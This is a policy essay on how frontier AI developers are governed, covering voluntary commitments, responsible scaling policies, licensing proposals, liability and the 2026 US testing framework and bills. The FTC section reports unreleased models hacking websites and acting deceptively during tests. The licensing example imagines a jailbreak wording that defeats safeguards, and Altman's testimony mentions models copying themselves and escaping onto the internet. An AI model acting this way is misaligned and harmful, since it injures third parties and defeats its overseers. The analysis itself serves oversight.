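1. **Testing before release.** Companies would have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The tests would cover biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, a model's control of physical or other systems, and harms to society such as bias.
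2. **Sharing information.** Companies would tell each other and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. **Protecting weights.** They would treat unreleased model weights as secrets, limit staff access to them and guard against theft by insiders.
4. **Rewarding outside reports.** They would offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who found flaws.
5. **Marking AI content.** They would develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI had made a sound recording or an image.
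6. **Publishing reports.** They would describe what each model could and could not do, which uses suited it, and what safety tests had found.
7. **Studying harms to society.** They would support research on bias, privacy and the protection of children, and would empower their trust and safety teams.
8. **Working on large problems.** They would develop AI for purposes such as cancer detection and climate change, and help students and workers benefit from it.

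The items vary greatly in how much they require of companies. Companies give up nothing by keeping part of item 6, since announcing what a model is good at can increase sales. Item 8 describes work that most companies wanted to do anyway. The demanding promises are in items 1 to 4, which can delay a release or reveal embarrassing facts. Item 7 is so vague that a company could hardly break it. Wang and colleagues ask what would count as enough progress on privacy or enough protection of children, which the three-page text does not define.

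When the second group of companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold for covered models from the best model in the industry to the signing company's own best model. This was sensible, because a company behind the frontier could otherwise have signed without promising anything about its next model. But the same eight commitments now applied to businesses that largely did not develop models, and the promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

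### An industry forum and the if-then rule

In the same month as the White House ceremony, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum gives its members a place to exchange information about risks, as item 2 requires, and publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. This matches the optimists' theory of Responsible Care, in which firms learn from one another. The forum has no equivalent of INPO's visiting inspectors or INPO's influence over insurance.

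Anthropic went further on 19 September 2023 with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The promises to the White House applied to every new frontier model in the same way, whereas Anthropic's rules became stricter as models became more capable. A rule of this kind works in four steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon.
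2. It designs tests for that ability and repeats them as its models improve.
3. It decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability would need, such as stronger security for the weights and filters on what users can ask.
4. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer holds the model back or stops training.

Such a rule is appealing because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the danger. Someone who thinks that AI will never help to build a weapon can accept strict safeguards for models that do, because they expect the safeguards never to apply. The rule also makes the burden depend on evidence, which answers part of the complaint that regulators were acting on speculation.

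Timing the tests is hard. Suppose a developer tests its models each time training compute grows fourfold, at 1 unit and then at 4, and a dangerous ability appears at 2 units. Between 2 and 4 units, the developer will be training models that have the ability without knowing it. To leave a safety margin, it has to treat weaker signs of the ability in the test at 1 unit as a warning. A wider margin means more false alarms, each of which could delay a product, so the company has a commercial reason to keep the margin narrow.

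The thresholds also need testable definitions. In a 2025 revision, Anthropic split its threshold for AI that does AI research into two levels. A model reaches the lower level when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one when it can dramatically speed up AI progress. The company sets these levels, runs the tests and judges the results, so each step depends on its good faith. Anthropic's board and staff could object, but no outsider could force the company to stop.

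### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI seemed to have a stronger internal check than its rivals. A non-profit board controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important.

The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying in a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but giving no example. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as board chairman and resigned the same day. Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, the largest of them, then offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Late on 21 November the company announced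 that Altman would come back. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

The directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the decision last, because the company's value lay in employees who could move to Microsoft, and many of them held shares that a collapse would have made worthless. Whatever powers its charter grants, a board is in a weak position against management if its only sanction would destroy the company.

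The episode is less useful as evidence about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even on her account, the directors might have won more support, and conceivably prevailed, if they had published their reasons. But INPO could pass its findings to a regulator, and OpenAI's directors had no comparable body to turn to.

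### How the companies scored

In July 2024, a year after the first commitments, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on information sharing and reporting. Wang and colleagues then made the first comprehensive assessment, covering the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

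Researchers turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the White House text. A company scored one point on an indicator if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

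The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it also had the least time.

| Promise | Indicators | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests of every listed risk |
| Sharing information | 4 | All 16 had joined some forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
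| Protecting weights | 3 | 11 companies scored zero and none scored full marks |
| Rewarding outside reports | 2 | Average of 34%, with 8 companies at zero |
| Marking AI content | 4 | Average of 92%, or 84% among the 8 companies that made audio or visual models |
| Publishing reports | 7 | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Studying harms to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
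| Working on large problems | 3 | None showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for this item in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The detailed scores fit 17%. The higher figure cannot be right, because if eleven companies scored nothing and the other five each got at most two of the three points, the average is at most 20.8%.

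The study measures what companies showed the public, which is less than what they did, so that low figure doesn't mean that most of them left their weights unprotected. Except in item 6, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and describing their defences in detail may help a thief. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights without obvious harm, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low score on rewards for outside reports, because a bounty works only if people know about it.

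The scoring was generous in other respects. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI content, several of them because they made no models that produce sound or images. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average of 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The study cannot separate the effects of membership, early signing and resources, because those six were also among the seven companies that signed in July 2023 and were mostly much larger or better funded than the rest. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, was not a member and scored only 37%. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. It recommends that future signatories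 report within six months on what they have changed.

In July 2025, a panel of experts also gave seven developers low grades in an assessment for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. Anthropic did best with a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable AI. The panel judged whether safety work was adequate as well as what companies disclosed, so its grades are not comparable with the earlier percentages. For the same reason, a company could have kept every promise of July 2023 and still have received a low grade.

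### Promises that companies loosened

A scorecard shows whether a company kept its promise at one moment, but the company can later change the promise. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, as Semafor describes it, the company would stop training once a model reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that pledge with more flexible responses and a safety roadmap.

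An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post says that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic asks how far Anthropic broke its word, and how far it had benefited from people who relied on that word. The post is right about the escape clause, but the clause weakens the case for using such policies in place of law. It allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to stop when racing against less careful rivals, which is when the pledge mattered most.

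OpenAI had written a similar exception into its safety framework in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each exception makes sense for a single company, but if every leading developer has one, a release by the least careful of them can give all the others grounds to loosen their own rules.

Thresholds that companies set for themselves can still lead them to disclose information. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR,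 an independent evaluator, had estimated that the company's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

The first half of the if-then rule worked as its designers hoped. Anthropic declared that it had crossed one of its own thresholds before the full effects arrived, which a firm intent on hiding bad news would not have done. But it did so in a document for investors, where securities law penalises misleading statements, so voluntary candour may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic can still largely choose and revise the safeguards in the second half of the rule.

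### The testing framework of August 2026

By 2026 the US government again preferred voluntary arrangements. Tech Policy Press's *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reported that some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. On 21 May President Trump declined to sign an early version of an order on frontier models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

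He signed a revised order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using any of these provisions to require a licence or approval.

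Compared with the 2023 commitments, the framework gives government experts a defined chance to test a model themselves. It is also much narrower, covering cyber abilities but not biological weapons or harms to society. It exempts open models, according to unnamed sources cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

Outsiders could check little more than that. The administration finished the framework by early August, but an official gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to hand over key documents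 to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

There is good reason to keep the tests secret, because a published test of hacking skill could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to the test. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who takes part and what happens after a model is tested. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

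The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. This would provide the informed outsiders whom King and Lenox thought necessary without making secret tests public, but a developer could still decline to take part without penalty.

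### What the FTC can demand

The FTC is using subpoenas to compel information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported the inquiry on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not disclosed before. In some of these, unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during tests. The subpoenas followed on 14 October. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each ran to more than 50 pages and also asked for marketing materials. These materials could contain the public statements needed to bring a deception case.

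Consumer law fits some of these events better than others. The FTC is used to handling false assurances to customers, but the owner of a hacked website may never have read the company's promises or bought anything from it. For that kind of harm, the agency would probably have to rely on its separate power over unfair practices, which covers substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. It is debatable whether an accident during the testing of an unreleased model qualifies.

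The FTC inquiry can still obtain information that none of the eight promises of 2023 made available to outsiders. Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what the companies chose to publish, whereas the FTC can demand internal records and testimony. If it compares those records with the companies' public statements, it could establish whether the companies kept promises that no scorecard has been able to check.

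## Licences, rules on uses, and lawsuits

The FTC can hold a company to what it told consumers, but several senators at the May 2023 hearing wanted to bind developers that had made no promises. Senator Graham named statutes, lawsuits and agencies as time-tested ways to protect people from a bad product. In Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, Altman and Marcus wanted an agency to review powerful models before the public could use them, Montgomery wanted statutes on particular uses, and Senator Hawley wanted injured people to be able to sue.

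| | Licensing | Rules on uses | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A plan to train or release a model above a threshold | Using AI for a listed purpose, such as hiring | An injury that leads to a lawsuit |
| Who decides | A licensing agency | Legislators list the uses, and the regulator for each field enforces the rules | A judge or jury |
| When it acts | Before training or release, and again if the agency withdraws the licence | Before and during the use | After the harm, though fear of a lawsuit can work earlier |
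| What evidence it needs | Tests and arguments from the developer that the model is safe enough | An assessment of how the system performs in that job | Proof from the victim of harm, of its cause and usually of carelessness |

The choice between licences, rules on uses, and lawsuits matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. Under licensing, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so it stays off the market while its safety is in doubt. If the law relies on liability instead, the model can stay on sale until someone proves in court that it harmed them. Under rules on uses, only companies that use the model for a listed purpose have to provide evidence.

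### What Altman and Marcus asked for

Senator Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Altman proposed these:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
2. Developers would have to meet safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. A model would have to pass before release.
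3. Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman could administer such rules himself. Altman replied that he loved his current job.

Marcus wanted AI models reviewed the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines. The developer would present a safety case arguing that the model's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. Another part of the reviewing body, or a separate body, would monitor models after release and could recall them. He also asked for public funding for research into making AI trustworthy.

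The two proposals overlap, but they would catch different dangers. Altman's standards are tests with a pass mark, which an agency can apply quickly and a developer can train for. Marcus's reviewers could ask about dangers that nobody had written a test for. His example was AutoGPT, a program by outside developers that gave OpenAI's models access to the internet and to source code. He traced it to something OpenAI had released only a few weeks earlier. A test of the model alone might have missed the security risk, but a reviewer could have asked what people were likely to connect to the model. However, the outcome of a review depends much more than a test result on who the reviewers are.

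Graham thought a licence would be the simplest tool. He said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and that the threat of being put out of business would give AI companies a reason to behave. Marcus's power of recall is less drastic because it removes only one product. An agency probably needs both, since a regulator that can only close companies will hesitate to act.

Senator Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that AI-generated images should carry a label, she pointed out that this did not require a licence. Altman agreed, and explained that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time. OpenAI's existing products would therefore probably not have needed one.

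### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker supported a new AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Hawley was more sceptical. He told the witnesses that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. Yet in September 2023 he and Blumenthal published a short framework for a law centred on a licensing body.

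The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require a licence to develop either a sophisticated general-purpose model or a model for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. Its example of a general-purpose model is GPT-4, which was already on the market, so the senators set their threshold well below Altman's.

To keep a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. An independent oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement. The proposal calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, which reflects Hawley's worry about agencies. It also includes his preferred remedy, a private right of action, which would let individuals sue over a breach without waiting for a public authority. Congress would also make clear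 that Section 230 does not protect AI companies.

The framework also included rules on uses. A company that used AI to make a decision against someone would have to tell that person and offer a review by a human. Blumenthal and Hawley treated the three approaches as parts of one law, but their framework was an outline and left out the hard details, such as how safe a model must be to get a licence.

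### One model from training to withdrawal

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, filled in some of those details. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, divided the making of a frontier model into assembling the hardware, training and release, and argued that rules should reach all three. Combining his scheme with the proposals from the hearing, an imagined model called Tern might go through these steps:

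1. The owner of a data centre obtains a licence to host frontier training, after showing that it can keep out thieves.
2. Tern's developer registers the model and applies to train it there. The application covers security, risk management and the tests that the developer will run.
3. The developer tests Tern once a month during training. In the third month Tern starts to give useful advice on making a dangerous virus. The developer reports this, and the agency demands tighter limits on staff access to the weights before training continues.
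4. The developer adds safeguards and applies for a licence to release Tern. The standard allows one dangerous answer in every 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards. Independent auditors make 3,000 attempts and get no dangerous answers.
5. The agency permits a release to one million people and, after two quiet months, to everyone.
6. Half a year later a user finds a wording that defeats the safeguards almost every time. The agency suspends the licence, and the developer switches Tern off on its own servers. It can repair the model and apply again, or challenge the decision in court.

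A licence that applied only to release would not have covered the third step. Smith is concerned that a rival state could steal a dangerous model from a badly protected data centre before its developer had sold anything.

The auditors' result in the fourth step is good evidence, within limits. If Tern gave a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent attempts would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. After only 300 attempts that chance would be 74%, so a clean result would be weak evidence. But the calculation covers only the kinds of attack the auditors tried, which did not include the wording in the sixth step. Smith thinks many models will probably show new abilities and weaknesses after passing their evaluations, so he would make monitoring after release a condition of the licence.

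Releasing Tern in stages follows a suggestion by Marcus, who told the senators that a company could try a product on a million or ten million people before a hundred million. A flaw that harms one user in 200,000 each month would cause about five cases a month among a million users, enough for someone to notice, and about 500 a month among a hundred million. A much rarer flaw would probably go unnoticed in the trial.

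Withdrawal is harder on customers than the sixth step suggests, because every business that had built a service on Tern would lose that service on the same day. If the developer had published Tern's weights, the agency could not shut the model down, because other people could run their own copies.

### Could licensing work at all?

The best-known objections of 2023 concerned feasibility. In June, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published an essay called *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that the cost of training a capable model was falling, so a government trying to keep such models out of the wrong hands would have to police more and more people. They also thought licensing would concentrate the market. If most products depended on a few models, a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it.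 They preferred to strengthen society's defences against the harms themselves, for example through better cybersecurity.

Falling costs limit what a licence can achieve, but it can still delay the spread of an ability. Suppose the cost of building a model with a given ability halves every year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in three years and about $3 million in five. A licence that only the richest developers need would delay the spread of that ability by a few years. The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. They could use it to build the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan wanted, which take time, so the two policies can support each other. Their warning about concentration is harder to answer, because having fewer developers makes supervision easier, which is part of what supporters of licensing want.

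In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and concluded that each could fail for technical or institutional reasons, or even make matters worse. The technical problem is severe for licensing, because an agency that refuses a licence needs a way to tell safe models from unsafe ones, and in 2023 there was no agreed test for this.

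Smith conceded that the science of evaluation was "very much in its infancy", but he took this as a reason to require more testing. His reply works for conditions that an agency can already check, such as whether a developer guards its weights, keeps records and reports incidents. Much of the Blumenthal-Hawley list is of this kind. The reply fails for a pass mark on dangerous abilities, because an agency with a poor test will approve some dangerous models and refuse some harmless ones, and it may never find out which. A sensible first licence would therefore have consisted mostly of conditions on the developer's conduct, with refusal reserved for clear cases, giving the agency much less control than the FDA has over medicines.

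### Rules for each use

Montgomery's precision regulation would apply to specific uses of AI, so no one would have to establish that a model is safe in general. A bank that wanted to use software to decide who gets a loan would have to test it for bias in lending and confirm that it had done so. This evidence is much easier to gather than evidence of general safety, because the assessor knows what the system is for and whom it could hurt. Part of the law already existed in 2023. Montgomery told the senators that a company that discriminates in hiring or lending is responsible whether a person or an AI tool made the decision. She also saw a danger in waiting for a new agency while companies escaped responsibility for harm they were already causing.

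Hirono replied that the same AI tool can write a funny joke or produce something that amounts to election fraud, and she did not see how a rule about uses could separate the two. Montgomery might have answered that the law can punish the fraud and ignore the joke. That works when the fraudster is a campaign with an office and a bank account, but not when the culprit is anonymous or abroad, because the developer is then the only party the law can reach. Rules on uses are also hard to apply to a chatbot offered directly to the public, because there is no bank or employer between the developer and the user to carry out an assessment.

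Montgomery wanted Congress to define the highest-risk uses of AI, but Senator Booker said that nobody knew all of them. A list written in 2023 would cover hiring and elections but might omit uses invented the following year. Under his questioning, Montgomery agreed that she could imagine a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI. She had already told Graham that some tools might need a licence, so she opposed an agency and licences less firmly than her opening statement suggested.

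Altman and Marcus accepted limits on how AI is used. Marcus wanted very tight rules on medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots. Senator Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid software capable of a harmful act, or only the act itself. Altman wanted the law to forbid both, reasoning that one safeguard may catch what another misses.

Montgomery praised the EU's draft AI Act because it ranked uses by risk and banned the worst. By the end of the year, though, European negotiators had also agreed to impose duties on the developers of general-purpose models. That fits Hirono's view that rules on uses are not enough alone. Such rules are still the better tool, however, where an identifiable organisation uses AI to make decisions about people.

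### Hawley's right to sue

Hawley asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed that Congress create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, alone or together in a class action. He saw this as a way to avoid relying on slow legislators or on agencies captured by the industry they regulate. Altman was puzzled, because he thought people could already sue OpenAI. Hawley answered that no federal law guaranteed that right for this kind of harm.

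Marcus thought the plan would make many lawyers wealthy. He said that a case can take a decade or more and that existing laws left gaps. A court can deal with one false statement about one person, but Marcus knew of no good legal answer to a foreign government that produced billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion. Marcus wanted to keep litigation but add other tools.

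Hawley was right that even a slow court can have a quick effect, because a company that expects to pay for an accident in ten years has a reason to prevent it now. But for the largest harms, the amount it expects to pay can be far too small. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. If a $500 million safeguard removed the danger, it would save the public more than it cost, but the company would spend more on it than it expected to save. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap only up to the insured sum, and compensation cannot undo deaths.

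The difficulty of proving causation reduces the incentive further. Marcus mentioned a chatbot that seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide. A family that sues over such a death usually has to show that the person would not have died without the chatbot, and the company can point to illness, debt or grief. After an attack with a biological weapon, the developer can point to the criminal's deliberate choice to attack, and the criminal may also have used textbooks or other models. If victims of the hypothetical accident could prove their case only one time in five, the developer's expected loss would fall from $100 million to $20 million.

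State attorneys general can sue as well as injured people, and they took OpenAI to court in October 2026. Suits by public officials avoid some of these difficulties. An attorney general can combine many scattered injuries in one case and pay for years of litigation. A state that sues over misleading assurances may also not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. These cases are closer to the shared enforcement in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework than to Hawley's proposal to open the courts to injured people, because public officials brought them.

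Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill, released in October 2026. The bill would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages.

### Approval without a licensing law

The US government has shown it can hold back a frontier model without a licensing statute. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what happened next.

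On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, ending public access to both. Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it had told the government about their participation. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch but the government had requested the limited release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

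The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only. It accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objected that the president decided alone, under secret standards, and could let a company with political friends release its model while making a rival wait. It wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and court review.

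These events answer part of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection by showing that a government can stop a closed model from a large American company within days. They do not show that officials could stop a model whose weights were already public. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the government was right about the models it held back without knowing the standard and the evidence it used.

### The bills of autumn 2026

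By September 2026 senators were negotiating a statutory version. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a draft under which the most advanced developers would owe a duty of care. They would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of these risks.

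A power to block is weaker than a licence requirement because a developer can go ahead unless the government objects in time, whereas a licence requires it to wait for approval. The government then has to find the dangerous models itself, and an overworked office will let more through. The draft partly makes up for this, since the commerce secretary could, according to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products.

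Duty of care is an old idea from liability law. Montgomery had told the 2023 hearing that IBM wanted companies to be liable if they failed to take reasonable care, and Blumenthal immediately noted that this would fit the right to sue that Hawley had proposed. The senators' 2026 draft would let an official enforce the duty before anyone was hurt. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, which left unanswered the question that had troubled critics of licensing in 2023.

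*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had not published a text and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign a bill. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had no agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill before the November election.

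Stricter proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them on 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Control over release | Who tests the model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September | Government may block, and the company may go to court | In dispute | Overridden for some risks |
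| MONITOR Act | Model needs approval | Independent verification organisations | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary may block it | Government evaluators inside the companies | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government may block, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Remain |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to what Altman requested in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would control the release of models and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The owner of a website that a model hacked during testing could then have a claim without being the developer's customer. The act is also the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim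 and colleagues consider its biggest problem, although the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by Representative Trahan's office (2026), a Commerce Department official would license and oversee the verification organisations that examine models, instead of licensing the models themselves. The bill also shows why such laws would not replace lawsuits. Its July text (Representative Trahan's office, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Separate deaths, like the suicide that Marcus mentioned, would fall outside that definition, however many there were.

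None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The White House has instead secured one part of Altman's plan, outside auditing, by agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Under Altman's plan, auditors would have checked models against standards that developers had to meet to keep their licences. Under the agreement, the companies hire the auditors themselves, and their dates for control standards are in January, after the auditors are due to start.

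## Safety rules written by companies and enforced by law

Under enforced self-regulation, a company writes its own safety rules and the state punishes breaches. This partly avoids the problem that licensing faced in 2023, which was the lack of a reliable test for dangerous models. Three American states have since passed frontier AI laws that follow this pattern, and the European Union uses a version of it.

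### Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982. He and Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, developed it in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought that a government's standard rules fit few firms well, but that firms left alone would often write rules to suit themselves. Their scheme works like this:

1. The government requires each firm to write rules for its own operations.
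2. A public agency hears from citizens' groups, then approves the draft or sends it back if it is too lax.
3. The firm sets up an internal compliance group to check that staff obey the rules.
4. If managers overrule the compliance group, the group must tell the agency.
5. The agency audits the compliance group, and a breach of the firm's approved rules counts as a breach of the law.

The agency begins with persuasion and a warning letter. If the firm resists, the agency moves to fines, then prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the agency returns to milder measures. Most cases should end with persuasion or a warning, but only because managers know the firm could lose its licence. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, was backed by a credible threat because an operator that ignored it risked a shutdown by the federal regulator.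 An agency has no such threat if it can only impose small fines, or if its only penalty is so drastic that nobody expects the agency to use it.

The American AI laws that follow this pattern mostly leave out the second step. A company must publish its rules, but no official has to approve them first. Publication costs the state very little and lets critics compare companies, but critics cannot make a company revise a weak draft.

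### Detailed rules or broad principles

Legislators still have to decide how specific the requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes principles from rules. A principle sets a goal, such as making frontier systems safe and secure, while a rule prescribes conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities with a particular protocol.

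Suppose a law required developers to test every new model with the same 200 virology questions. Developers would know exactly what to do, and an inspector could easily check compliance. But developers could train their models to answer those questions, and the results might soon become meaningless. Such tests also go out of date, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did. A principle such as "keep the risk of a biological attack low" stays current, but a developer cannot be sure when it has done enough, and a regulator will find a breach expensive to prove.

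Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, while regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and adding more rules later. Their advice depends on seven assumptions, including that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. These two are in tension, but both can be true if judging practices is easier than writing rules, which it often is. An official who compares five companies' policies can see that one company tests far less than the others, without knowing how much testing is ideal. But the comparison fails if all five policies are weak, which is why Schuett and colleagues also want governments to build their own expertise urgently. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

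### A federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the closest the United States came that year to a binding federal rule on frontier models. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of very powerful models report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. According to Schuett and colleagues, the duty covered only systems more advanced than any that existed.

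A president needs authority from Congress to impose such a duty on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. Critics objected that Congress had meant the statute for securing military supplies, not supervising software. The order did not require developers to have a safety policy or meet any standard, so a company could report alarming test results and still release the model.

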